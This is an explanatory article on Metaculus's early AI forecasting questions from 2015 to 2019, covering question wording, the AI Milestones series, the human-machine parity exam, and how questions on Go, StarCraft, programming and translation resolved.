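# Early Metaculus questions on AI and human-level AI, 2016 to 2019

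## What did Metaculus ask about AI before 2020?

Metaculus is a public website where people forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Gregory Laughlin, both of the University of California, Santa Cruz, created it in 2015 with Max Wainwright, a former postdoctoral researcher. They wanted to test whether a crowd of volunteers, many of them not specialists, could produce probabilities that planners and research funders could use. The organisers of an earlier US government-funded effort, the Good Judgment Project, had found that crowds could forecast geopolitics remarkably well. Metaculus had about 1,300 registered users when Science News profiled it in 2016 in *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*.

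AI was part of the reason for building Metaculus. Aguirre was also a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on powerful new technologies, and told Filan (2025), an AI safety podcast host, that the two projects began together. Steering a technology requires some idea of what is coming and who is good at predicting it. At the time, general-purpose AI looked decades away, or centuries away to some people. The connection continued in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), where Aguirre discussed how to predict AI progress better.

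In 2025, Aguirre thought the forecasts themselves had been of surprisingly little use to the institute. Whether an event is 70% or 80% likely hardly ever changes a decision, Aguirre told Filan, but working out exactly what would count as the event is valuable almost regardless of the outcome. That view is relevant to the early AI questions, several of which had problems with their wording.

### From question to answer

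A Metaculus question has a title, background, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding its answer. A binary question has a yes-or-no answer, and each user gives a probability, originally by moving a slider between 0% and 100%. In date and numeric questions, users spread their probability over a range of dates or quantities.

The site then combines the individual forecasts into a community prediction, which is usually their median, with newer forecasts weighted more heavily. Metaculus also computed a second combined forecast, the Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to users with better track records.

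Metaculus shows quartiles for date questions because the median alone doesn't show how unsure the forecasters were. A typical example is *When will programs write programs for us?*, which opened on 31 December 2016 and closed on 1 January 2020. At closing, the combined forecast of its 170 users put 25% of the probability before 27 March 2023, 50% before 16 November 2026 (the median) and 75% before July 2032. The nine-year gap between the first and last dates is a measure of their uncertainty.

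After a question's closing date nobody can change a forecast, but the question may resolve much later (in this case on 7 July 2021, a year and a half after closing). If the outcome can't be determined under the rules, Metaculus declares an ambiguous resolution and nobody gains or loses points. It did this for Anthony's *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2018), on which 77 people had forecast.

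Forecasts should be judged over many questions, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was good. Metaculus users gave Britain a 32% chance of voting to leave the European Union, and it voted to leave. Aguirre replied to Science News that the site exists to supply the probability, not a yes or no. In an early review of more than 2,000 individual predictions, events that users called 80% likely happened about eight times in ten. That was encouraging, but the review covered every subject on the site, and AI was a small share of them.

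### The first AI questions, 2015 and 2016

A rough count suggests that AI made up a small share of Metaculus's early questions. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, lists 100 resolved binary questions that Metaculus opened between October 2015 and April 2016. Most concern physics, space, medicine or politics, and fourteen concern AI, robots or self-driving cars.

Some of the fourteen questions were about contests. In December 2015 Metaculus asked whether a program would beat a professional at the board game Go during 2016, and within three months it had added two questions on the match between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Others were about products, such as fully autonomous cars by 2018 or a self-driving ride service by the end of 2018. A couple were about how people would react to AI. In March 2016, for example, Metaculus asked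 whether candidates in the US presidential primaries would continue to ignore automation, and that May it ruled that they had. The rest were about what an AI system could do, and these were the most loosely worded.

Metaculus asked, for example, whether AI systems that can write a synopsis of a video would "soon exist". The rules, preserved in a second Hugging Face dataset, required someone to announce and demonstrate such a system by 1 July 2016. It had to work on a varied set of short videos, with accuracy "comparable" to that of Google's photo-captioning system when Google first announced it. The rules did not define "comparable". They named no test, judge or threshold, and there is no common scale of accuracy for describing a sequence of events and captioning a still photograph. The community prediction was 69% on 2 November 2015 and 42% on 31 January 2016. The question resolved no in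 August.

The question about robots harming people had a different fault. Its title borrowed the language of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics and set the period as "in the coming months". Under the rules in the Hugging Face data, the answer would be yes if one of the top 25 news outlets by traffic reported by 1 March 2016 that a robot, autonomous system or AI system had directly caused physical harm to a person, through an error, a "choice" or a failure to act. This was a low bar, because news outlets cover accidents like the one cited in the background text, in which an industrial robot had recently killed a factory worker in Germany. Forecasters had to guess how strictly the site would read "robot" and "error" as much as how dangerous robots were. Only 16 people forecast on the question. The community prediction rose from 20% on 2 November to 41% on 28 December 2015, and the answer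 was no.

In January 2016, Metaculus asked "Will an AI successfully masquerade as human for 20 questions by 2017?" The title alone does not specify who asks the questions or how many people the AI must fool, and "by 2017" could mean the start of the year or the end. Hugging Face lists the question as resolved no on 18 November 2017, which does not fit either reading neatly. Three more questions from April 2016 shared the title "A is in the I of the beholder" and had subtitles such as "it's beAIutiful!" that do not state a question. They also resolved no, the last in January 2019.

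Some early questions were more clearly defined. In November 2015, Metaculus asked whether the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional society for AI researchers, would vote on and adopt a formal position on autonomous weapons at its meeting of 12 to 17 February 2016. The community prediction was 20% on 26 December, and the question resolved no the day after the meeting ended. This question was easy to write well because a vote is a recorded event, whereas asking if an AI can do something requires someone to decide what would demonstrate it.

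### The AI Milestones series

Most of those first questions also had short horizons, from a few months to about three years. None was about when machines would match people in general ability. Metaculus turned to that subject on 2 January 2017, when it launched the AI Milestones series with 16 questions, and it added more later.

Metaculus' announcement, *When will AI arrive?*, opens with the disagreement among credible researchers, whose estimates for human-level AI ranged from ten years to "never". Metaculus hoped to collect forecasts from many well-informed people, follow how they changed over the years, and weight them by each forecaster's record. The weighting distinguished this plan from expert surveys, which can collect forecasts and, if repeated, track changes, but usually have no way to tell which experts have been right before. Metaculus planned to mix near and distant questions,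 which mattered for the weighting because forecasters can build a record only on questions that resolve.

The table lists every subject in the announcement. Titles and types appear where a known question matches the description.

| Group | Subject | Matching question and type |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and driving | Robots with human fine-motor skill | Title not given |
| | Robots for general assembly work | Title not given |
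| | Autonomous trucks | Title not given |
| | Autonomous taxis | Title not given |
| Assistants, transcription and programming | A chatbot prize | Title not given |
| | Speech transcription | Title not given |
| | Low-level programming | "When will programs write programs for us?" (date) |
| Games | Poker | Title not given |
| | Angry Birds | Title not given |
| | StarCraft II | Title not given |
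| | World Cup football | Title not given |
| Tests of intelligence | Turing test, through the Loebner Prize | Title not given |
| | Winograd Schema competition | Title not given |
| | A broad exam against three capable humans | "Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?" (binary) |
| AI that writes AI-level programs | Programs as capable as the people who program AI | "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?" (date) |

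That makes 15 subjects, so at least one of the 16 launch questions is unidentified, or two if a single question covered both kinds of robot skill. The matches for the two programming questions are based on their subjects. The first also fits by date, because it opened two days before the announcement. The second is listed, with 626 forecasters, among the related questions on the page for LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* (2023).

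Each subject was chosen for what it would indicate about AI. The labour questions concerned jobs that AI might take over. The games, like chess and Go before them, could mark progress in both particular and more general skills: poker involves hidden information, Angry Birds requires some grasp of how objects fall and break, and football requires a body. The Loebner Prize was an annual, judged version of the Turing test in which programs tried to pass for human in conversation. A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun that can only be interpreted with common sense. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows at once that "it" is the trophy, and the hope was that a program could not work this out by surface tricks.

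Tying a question to an existing competition fixed much of the vagueness of the 2015 and 2016 questions, because someone else would run the test and publish a score. But the question then depended on the competition continuing and on capable teams entering.

The last two rows of the table concern general intelligence. One is the parity question, about the exam that Metaculus said would display human parity in "general-purpose problem solving capability". The question opened on 1 December 2016, a month before the series. The announcement presents it as a question of when parity would come, but users could only give a probability that it would come before 2040, so their forecasts never contained a full timeline. The other question is about programs that could write programs as capable as AI programmers. Metaculus argued that such programs would almost certainly be able to improve themselves,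 or at least to multiply human-level systems very quickly, and that either would probably bring on something like a "singularity".

### Later questions and a separate AI site

Metaculus kept adding AI questions after the launch, more often about the field's inputs and output than about machines matching people. Anthony (2017), in *How much participation in the "general AI challenge"?*, asked about entries to a new contest, and 39 people forecast. Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* drew 141 forecasters and was about whether training would reach roughly 6 × 10²³ calculations before the end of 2018. In August 2019, Tamay (2019) asked how many AI papers would appear on the preprint site arXiv that year. The 42 forecasters collectively predicted about 27,400, and the actual count was 27,050. Such questions are easy to resolve, but it is much less clear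 what a correct answer implies about the arrival of human-level AI.

By then, a more organised effort had begun at a separate address, ai.metaculus.com. Its launch date is uncertain, but it was running by 22 January 2019, when jacobklagerros (2019), in *The AI Fermi Prize*, offered its two best commenters $400 and $200 every two weeks. A week later, Lagerros (2019), in *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform*, described it as a live test version for invited users. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber ran it with money from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports work on risks to human survival. They wanted forecasts that AI safety and policy organisations could use in their decisions. Their users already included people from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, as well as "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

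Much of the prize money was for the kind of work that Aguirre would later call the valuable part. One of the sample contributions on the prize page dealt with AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which critics thought had an unfair advantage in the number of actions it could take per minute. The commenter proposed going back to the named sceptics to decide whether a later system played fairly. The question would resolve yes if at least half of those who had commented on the new system agreed that it had no such advantage, so it could be resolved by counting opinions rather than by defining fairness. Lagerros and Goldhaber also worked with Metaculus users on a shared dictionary of AI terms for question writers. Their project's site, Parallel Forecast, presents the dictionary as a standard for interpreting terms in forecasting, not as a ruling on what AI researchers should mean by them.

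The prize stopped after four rounds, in March 2019, but the subdomain continued. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) dates a series of questions there to late 2019 and early 2020, evidently a later batch than the one Lagerros had advertised. By 2023, 34 of them had resolved, 23 binary and 11 numeric or date questions. The forecasters were a mixture of Metaculus's best performers and AI safety experts. Metaculus did not publish the questions on its main site, so ordinary users who might have forecast on the milestone series did not see them. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, separately funded a $100,000 contract in July 2019 for work on forecasting the future of machine learning, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019).

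The main site also has two questions on AI catastrophe, from a set named after Ragnarök, the end of the world in Norse myth. The first is whether a failure of AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. The second is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will cut the human population by 95% or more. In June 2026 Metaculus showed community predictions of 25% on the first, from 468 forecasters, and 30% on the second, from 329. If both questions mean the same thing by an AI catastrophe, multiplying these gives a chance of about 7.5% that a global catastrophe, if it happened, would be an AI catastrophe that cut the population by at least 95%. Because both questions are conditional, they don't give the probability that a catastrophe will happen at all. Points also give users little incentive to forecast the second question accurately, since anyone who correctly predicted yes would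 probably not survive to collect them. The other questions in this section certainly opened before 2020, apart from some on the subdomain, but the listing has no opening date for either Ragnarök question, so theirs are unconfirmed.

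## What did the human-machine parity question ask, and how has its forecast moved?

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) is a Metaculus question with a 23-year horizon, and its answer depends on a single exam. Users can forecast on it until 1 January 2035, and Metaculus plans to resolve it on 1 January 2040.

### The exam

The description of the exam also appears in Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a version of the question with an earlier deadline. Manifold is a site where people trade on future events, mostly with play money. In the exam, three expert interviewers question a machine and three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science. The students must come from top-25 research universities on some recognised list, and the interviewers have no say in choosing them. For two hours,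 the interviewers electronically put the same series of questions to all four candidates, in text, images, speech or any other form. They choose the questions and are supposed to pick ones that favour the humans. All the candidates can use the internet, but they cannot consult other people, and the students cannot consult the machine. A disinterested outsider then marks the answers without knowing who gave them.

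Manifold's copy does not give the passing score. In its 2017 announcement, Metaculus wrote of a machine that could "out-compete a trio" of capable humans, which might mean coming first or just beating most of them. If the machine were exactly as good as the students, so that every order of finish was equally likely, it would come first 25% of the time but beat at least two of the three students 50% of the time, which is closer to what "parity" normally means. More attempts would also make a pass more likely. If five such machines each took a separate exam and had to come first, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 76%.

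Some readers have mistaken the exam for a Turing test. Scott Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), which describes interviewers trying to work out which party is the AI. But the parity exam requires a machine to outscore people, so it would get the marks for solving a hard integral in half a second, which would reveal it as a machine in a Turing test.

The internet rule no longer works well because it stops the students from consulting the candidate machine but does not mention other AI systems. A student with a browser can now put an exam question to a chatbot, and the exam would then partly compare one AI system with another. The creator of the Manifold version edited the rules to ban everyone from consulting other AI systems. Ordinary search engines are still allowed, but the organiser should try to hide the AI-written answers that appear above some search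 results. The creator also let the interviewers think up new questions during the exam. These changes apply only to the Manifold market, not to the Metaculus question.

### What the exam leaves out

A two-hour exam can test knowledge, reasoning, explanation and the use of sources, but not whether a system could run a research project for a year. It also cannot test physical skill, because everything happens electronically. There is no limit on cost, so a machine that needed a whole data centre could still pass.

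*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, set a much harder standard. It defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. A subset of them instead answered a logically similar question about the full automation of labour, and their 50% point was 122 years away. Because a change of wording can move a forecast by 77 years, a forecast about an exam can't be used as a forecast about all human work.

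The exam may be harder than it looks, though, because the copied text doesn't restrict the questions to the students' three technical subjects. Interviewers who know AI systems well could spend the two hours on tasks those systems still do badly, such as reading a poorly drawn diagram, and a machine that could do most office work might fail.

### The forecast since 2021

The dated forecasts begin more than four years after the question opened. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, cited the parity forecast in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) as one of several indications of when powerful AI might arrive. The later forecasts come from Metaculus pages.

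| Date | Community prediction | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April 2021 | 54% | Not given |
| October 2024 | 97.5% | 1,386 |
| September 2025 | 96% | About 2,700 |
| November 2025 | 96% | About 2,800 |

The first figure, 54%, was already high by the standards of AI researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports surveys from 2016 and 2019 in which four samples of researchers gave human-level or high-level machine intelligence a chance of between 8% and 22% by 2040. Some of the gap is probably because passing an exam is an easier standard than doing every task. Some may be because the Metaculus figure came two years after the later survey. Metaculus users may also have been more optimistic about AI than researchers were, but these numbers aren't enough to isolate that effect.

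The forecast rose from slightly better than even in April 2021 to near certainty in October 2024. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in that period and are the obvious possible causes, but these two values alone don't show whether the forecast jumped when those systems came out or climbed steadily.

In October 2024, Anthony's question had a median of 97.5% but a mean of only 83.2%, because low forecasts pull the mean down more than the median. If both figures weight users in the same way, the lower half of the forecasts must have averaged between 66% and 69%. So a sizeable group of users had doubts, but we can't tell from these two figures how strong those doubts were. The mean would have been about 83% if 15% of users had said 2% and the rest 97.5%, or if 30% had said 50% and the rest 97.5%.

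Some of the doubters may have expected that nobody would hold the exam, whatever AI could do, and others may have made a forecast years earlier and never returned to it.

By September 2025 the community prediction had slipped to 96%, according to the list of related questions in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The latest dated value, from November 2025, was also 96%, and Anthony's question had not resolved by then.

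### Would a jump in the forecast mean a jump in AI?

By February 2021 Metaculus also had a question about the parity forecast itself, Tamay's *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* Tamay wanted to know whether AI would reach human level through a sudden leap (a "discontinuity") or many small steps. The question text, which Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces, defines a discontinuity as an advance that takes some measure of progress well above what past progress would suggest. Tamay was concerned that a leap could put one AI developer far ahead of all the others. There is no agreed measure of progress towards human-level AI, so Tamay used the parity forecast instead.

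Tamay's question resolves yes if the odds on parity at least triple within any two-month period before the closing date, in both the community prediction and the Metaculus prediction. The odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, or p/(1 − p). A forecast of 60% has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Tripling those odds gives 4.5, which corresponds to a forecast of 4.5/5.5, or 81.8%. In general, a forecast of p has to rise to at least 3p/(1 + 2p).

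| Starting forecast | Odds | Tripled odds | Forecast needed | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 1.17 | 3.52 | 77.9% | 23.9 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 81.8% | 21.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 12 | 92.3% | 12.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 96% | 24 | 72 | 98.6% | 2.6 |
| 97.5% | 39 | 117 | 99.2% | 1.7 |

Using odds is well justified, because under Bayes' rule a forecaster should triple their odds on seeing evidence that is three times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no. In principle, a tripling therefore requires equally strong evidence at 60% and at 96%. In practice, few people can tell a 96% chance from a 98.6% chance. When Tamay wrote the question, a tripling probably required a dramatic change of mind. At the levels of 2024 and 2025, a modest number of users rounding up from 96% to 99% might be enough.

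Tamay's question is about the speed of the change, so the forecast could also rise a long way without ever triggering the rule. From April 2021 to October 2024 the odds rose 33-fold, from about 1.17 to 39. Spread evenly over 21 two-month periods, that is about 18% per period, far short of a tripling.

A jump in a Metaculus forecast has reflected a real advance before. Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that the forecast on Metaculus' 2015 Go question rose from 30% before AlphaGo's match with the professional Fan Hui to 90% afterwards, a 21-fold increase in the odds. AlphaGo was much stronger than outsiders had expected. But it won that match in October 2015, and DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. The jump followed the announcement, months after AlphaGo had become that strong, so it can't show whether the program had improved suddenly or gradually inside DeepMind.

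New forecasters can also move the number. A rule of thumb among users is that a question with n forecasters needs about √n new forecasts for the community prediction to change substantially. With 1,386 forecasters that is about 37 people, and a popular podcast or news story could easily bring in that many. Tamay's rule reduces this effect somewhat, because newcomers have no record and so counted for less in the Metaculus prediction. It helps less if experienced users return after a long absence. The forecast could then adjust to several years of gradual progress within a few weeks, making that progress look sudden.

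The later parity figures support this objection. Between October 2024 and November 2025 the number of forecasters roughly doubled, and the odds fell from 39 to 24. AI systems did not get worse at exams during that year, so something other than a change in the technology caused this drop of more than a third. Probably the newcomers were more cautious, or some users had begun to worry about how the question would resolve. The measure can also miss a real leap if forecasters saw it coming or were already close to 100%.

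In October 2024 the community prediction on Tamay's question was 80%, from 526 forecasters, with a mean of 76.8%. That is compatible with a low chance of a shock in any one two-month period, because about 61 such periods remained before January 2035. If each had the same independent chance of a tripling, 2.6% per period would give 80% overall. The rule also allows overlapping periods, which give a tripling more opportunities to count. Manifold's market, which resolves the same way as the Metaculus question, was still trading at 76% in December 2025, so Metaculus had probably not resolved the question by then.

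### A test that nobody has to run

By the second half of 2026, there was strong evidence that AI could handle the mathematical part of the exam. *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai that July. A year earlier, AI models had reached gold-medal standard but had all failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. The post also reports that AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months, and that formal proof checkers confirmed the results.

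Like the parity exam, the Olympiad sets short, hard problems that are timed and graded, although it is for school students. The open questions are much harder than anything a graduate student could be expected to solve in two hours. Theoretical computer science also relies largely on proofs, so much of the same ability should carry over. The graduate students' best chance would be that the interviewers could look for weaknesses outside mathematics, but that would probably not be enough.

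Even so, none of these results is a pass, because the question describes a particular exam and the text that Manifold copied does not name anyone to hold it. The exam would be inexpensive, since three interviewers, three students and a marker could complete it in an afternoon. But there is no prize, and people would learn less from organising it as they became more certain that the machine would win.

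By comparison, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. Both have money and reputation at stake, so someone has a reason to make sure the test takes place. As of September 2025, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the test in that bet.

The Manifold version of the parity question will resolve even if no machine takes the exam. It resolves yes if a machine passes before 2030, and no if a state-of-the-art system takes the exam in 2029 and fails. Otherwise, it pays out according to the creator's own estimate of the probability that an existing AI system could pass, so traders are partly betting on one person's opinion. To limit the conflict of interest, the creator promised not to trade.

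A Metaculus administrator might resolve the question based on a judgment that AI could clearly pass, or might require an actual exam. Metaculus could also annul the question. Metaculus says in its *FAQ* that it specifies questions carefully so that everyone knows beforehand which outcomes count, but it has annulled long-running AI questions before. By June 2026, it had annulled *When will an AI program be better than humans*, which was about making Metaculus forecasts and had drawn 185 forecasters.

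These possibilities affect what a forecast of 96% means. If users thought there was a one-in-five chance that nobody would hold the exam and that Metaculus would then resolve the question as no, they should not have gone above 80%, however capable they expected AI to become. If they expected Metaculus to annul the question instead, they could ignore that risk, since they would lose no points. The 96% therefore combines a forecast that machines will be good enough with a belief that the question is unlikely to resolve as no for lack of an exam.

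## How did the milestone questions turn out?

The table shows how eleven early AI questions turned out. Some belong to the AI Milestones series or cover the same subjects, and others come from the year before its launch or the three years after. For date questions, the forecast is the median, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

| Question | Opened | Last forecast | Forecast as of | Outcome |
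|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats a Go professional in 2016 | 22 Dec 2015 | 90% | 1 Mar 2016 | Yes |
| Fully autonomous cars by 2018 | 31 Dec 2015 | 35% | 1 Mar 2016 | No |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Early 2016 | About 64% | Early Mar 2016 | Yes |
| Lee wins any of the last three games | Mar 2016 | 25% | Mar 2016 | Yes |
| AI wins the 2017 Angry Birds challenge | 6 Oct 2016 | 60% | 1 Jun 2017 | No |
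| Programs write programs for us | 31 Dec 2016 | Nov 2026 (Mar 2023 to Jul 2032) | 1 Jan 2020 | 7 Jul 2021 |
| Machine translation reaches a set score | 7 Aug 2017 | Jan 2021 (Aug 2019 to Aug 2023) | 3 Aug 2018 | 2 Oct 2018 |
| Best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd challenge | 16 Jun 2018 | 88.7% | 1 May 2020 | Ambiguous |
| Impressive defeat of a StarCraft II professional | Not given | 8 Aug 2019 (29 Jan 2019 to 29 Jul 2020) | By Jan 2019 | 24 Jan 2019 |
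| Robot wins a significant live poker competition | 4 Mar 2019 | Mar 2030 | Oct 2025 | Still open in Oct 2025 |
| AI defeats a top-10 StarCraft II player | 17 Nov 2019 | After 30 Nov 2023 | 30 Nov 2023 | Not by 30 Nov 2023 |

Both times that a binary forecast ended on the wrong side of 50%, users had expected too much of AI. But they had apparently expected too little on programming, translation and the first StarCraft question, which all resolved before the lower quartile of the forecast.

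### Go, and what a final forecast hides

Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) closed with a community prediction of 90%, two weeks before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But its baseline score was −4.4, slightly worse than if users had predicted 50% the whole time.

The baseline score is 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 100% scores 100, 90% scores 85, 50% scores 0, and 30% scores −74. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site averages the score over the time a question is open, so a forecast that stood for a month counts much more than one that stood for a day.

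The Go question was open for 70 days. On day 36, 27 January 2016, Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team announced the victory over the European champion Fan Hui, in a mailing-list message that Persson (2016) quotes. If the forecast was constant until then and 90% for the remaining 34 days, the earlier forecast must have been about 27% to give an average of −4.4. This is close to the 30% that Scott Alexander remembered. So users thought the result unlikely for the first half of the time the question was open, and the 90% mostly reflects news that everyone had by then.

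Forecasters had some reason not to give a higher probability. According to Astral Codex Ten, people debated whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. The match had also taken place in October 2015, and the question was about 2016.

Users were less sure that AlphaGo would beat Lee, one of the best players in the world. They gave it about a 64% chance just before the match, and the forecast on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, was 65%. AlphaGo won by four games to one.

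After AlphaGo had won the first two games, Metaculus asked *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* The community prediction was 25%, which is about 9% per game if the games were independent. Lee lost the third game and won the fourth, in which AlphaGo made a mistake after his brilliant 78th move, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). The community prediction's baseline score was −109.3. A constant 25% would have scored −100, so the forecast must have been low throughout. The 73 forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half ranging from 10% to 59%.

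### Angry Birds, StarCraft and poker

Seven months after Lee's defeat, Metaculus opened a question on Angry Birds, a game that looks much easier than Go. The player launches birds from a slingshot to knock down structures. *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) closed at 60% and resolved No, with a baseline score of −42.6. A steady 60% forecast would have scored −32, so users had on average given AI a slightly higher chance of winning, around 63%.

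The contest took place in Melbourne that August, and humans won. The International Center for Computational Logic's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* (2017) reports that people were still undefeated at the game. Users may have carried over too much optimism from Go, where a large and well-funded laboratory had worked on a single problem. In 2025, Metaculus still had an open question on when AI would play Angry Birds better than the best humans, and the median prediction of its 41 forecasters was May 2026.

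For StarCraft II, the error was in the other direction, but it was small. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, the lower quartile was 29 January 2019. The question resolved five days earlier, on 24 January, when DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had beaten the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. They had played on 19 December, so if Metaculus had used the match date, the result would have come 41 days before the lower quartile. Questions about the timing of a laboratory's private work need to specify whether the date of the event or the date of the announcement counts.

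Complaints about AlphaStar's speed also made it debatable whether its win was "impressive", the word used in the question's title. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, agrees that superhuman speed and accuracy mostly explain the win, but finds a fair comparison harder to make than it looks.

Ten months later, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) had a more definite opponent. It had 154 forecasters, and its limit of 30 November 2023 passed without a win. The lack of a win is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Scientific American reports that AlphaStar's final version could not beat the world's best player after a cumulative 44 days of training, but that DeepMind considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University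 of Newfoundland, thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. After DeepMind stopped, there may have been nobody else with both the means and a reason to build a stronger player.

A program beat elite poker professionals in 2019, but Metaculus' *When will a robot poker player win a significant live (not online)* (2019) requires a robot to win a live event. That extra condition means someone would have to build the robot and a tournament would have to let it play. The question has 81 forecasters and does not close until 2220.

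### Driving, programming and translation

*Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015) was open for only two months and closed to forecasts long before its deadline. The 198 people who forecast on it gave a 35% chance of yes, and it resolved no on 9 January 2018. A 35% forecast is compatible with that answer, but the technology was not nearly ready. In September 2025, Metaculus users still did not expect cars with the highest level of autonomy, which can drive anywhere without a human, to be on sale until August 2029, although Waymo was running driverless taxis in 11 American cities by 2026.

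Users made a larger error on programming. *When will programs write programs for us?* resolved on 7 July 2021, more than 20 months before users' lower quartile and over five years before their median. The reason was probably Codex, a language model trained on public code, whose results OpenAI published the same day. Given short descriptions of what a piece of Python code should do, Codex wrote correct code for 28.8% of the test problems, while GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model, solved none. If Codex did settle the question, the rules must have required much less than the title suggests, since Codex failed most of these short exercises.

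The timing was also unkind to the forecasters. They could not change their forecasts after 1 January 2020, five months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3.

Even so, Metaculus gives the community a positive baseline score of 9.3. The score for a date question compares the probability density the forecast put on the actual date with that of a flat distribution over the question's whole range. A score of 9.3 means the forecast's density was about 1.2 times that of the flat distribution, averaged over the life of the question. A positive score is therefore a modest achievement, and forecasters can earn one even when the event comes years before their median.

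Anthony's related question, *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, had closed at 63% with 108 forecasters and was awaiting resolution.

The rules for the translation question required less than its title suggests. *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score" comparable to that* (2017) is about matching professional human translators. The measure was BLEU, an automatic score that IBM introduced in 2002 and that rises as a machine's output gets closer to human translations. Metaculus took 50 as comparable to a professional. The record for English to French was 40.56, and the question's author set the threshold at 45, about halfway from the record to the professional level.

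One did so by 2 October 2018. When forecasting closed two months earlier, the median forecast was January 2021 and the lower quartile was August 2019. Forecasters clearly underestimated progress on BLEU, but anyone who reads only the title and the outcome would wrongly conclude that machines had matched professional translators by 2018.

### Contests that stopped

Some of the contests behind the questions did not last. IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* reports that the challenge drew only six entries in 2016. The best of them answered 58% of the 60 questions correctly, while random answers would have scored 44%. The organisers hoped for many more entries in 2018.

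The competition did not last. Commonsense Reasoning, the group promoting the challenge, says it ran the contest in 2016 and offered it in 2018. By 2019 the sponsor, Nuance Communications, had withdrawn along with its $25,000 prize. Anthony had opened the question on the 2019/2020 contest in June 2018, and users forecast until May 2020. Their final estimate of the best score was 88.7%. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on December 31, 2020, because there was no contest score.

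The forecasters may well have been right about the technology. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that several AI systems had scored above 90% on Winograd schemas by 2019. These were large language models that researchers had trained further on problems of the same kind.

A question about the best published result would have had an answer. It would also have been easier for a system to satisfy without much understanding, because researchers can tune a system to a public set of problems for years, while a contest can use unseen ones. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe schemas as pairs of sentences that differ in only one or two words, which change what the pronoun refers to. The pairing was meant to guard against surface tricks, but it could not keep the problems secret.

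The Loebner Prize, the annual Turing test contest, also ended, with its last contest in 2019. The Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* has a date range that begins in October 2021, so it was probably written after the last contest. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, before Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous.

### Does the pattern hold across more questions?

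Eleven questions are too few to judge how accurate the crowd's forecasts were. In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, published a study of all 259 AI questions then on Metaculus, including 90 only on the separate AI site. Most had not yet resolved.

Dillon used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. This avoids rewarding users for late forecasts made when the answer was already obvious. For the Go question, that would have been the forecast of 8 January 2016, when users still thought a win unlikely, instead of the final 90%.

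For binary questions, Dillon calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The community scored 0.2027, which is only modestly better than always forecasting 50% and about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by always forecasting either 28% or 72%.

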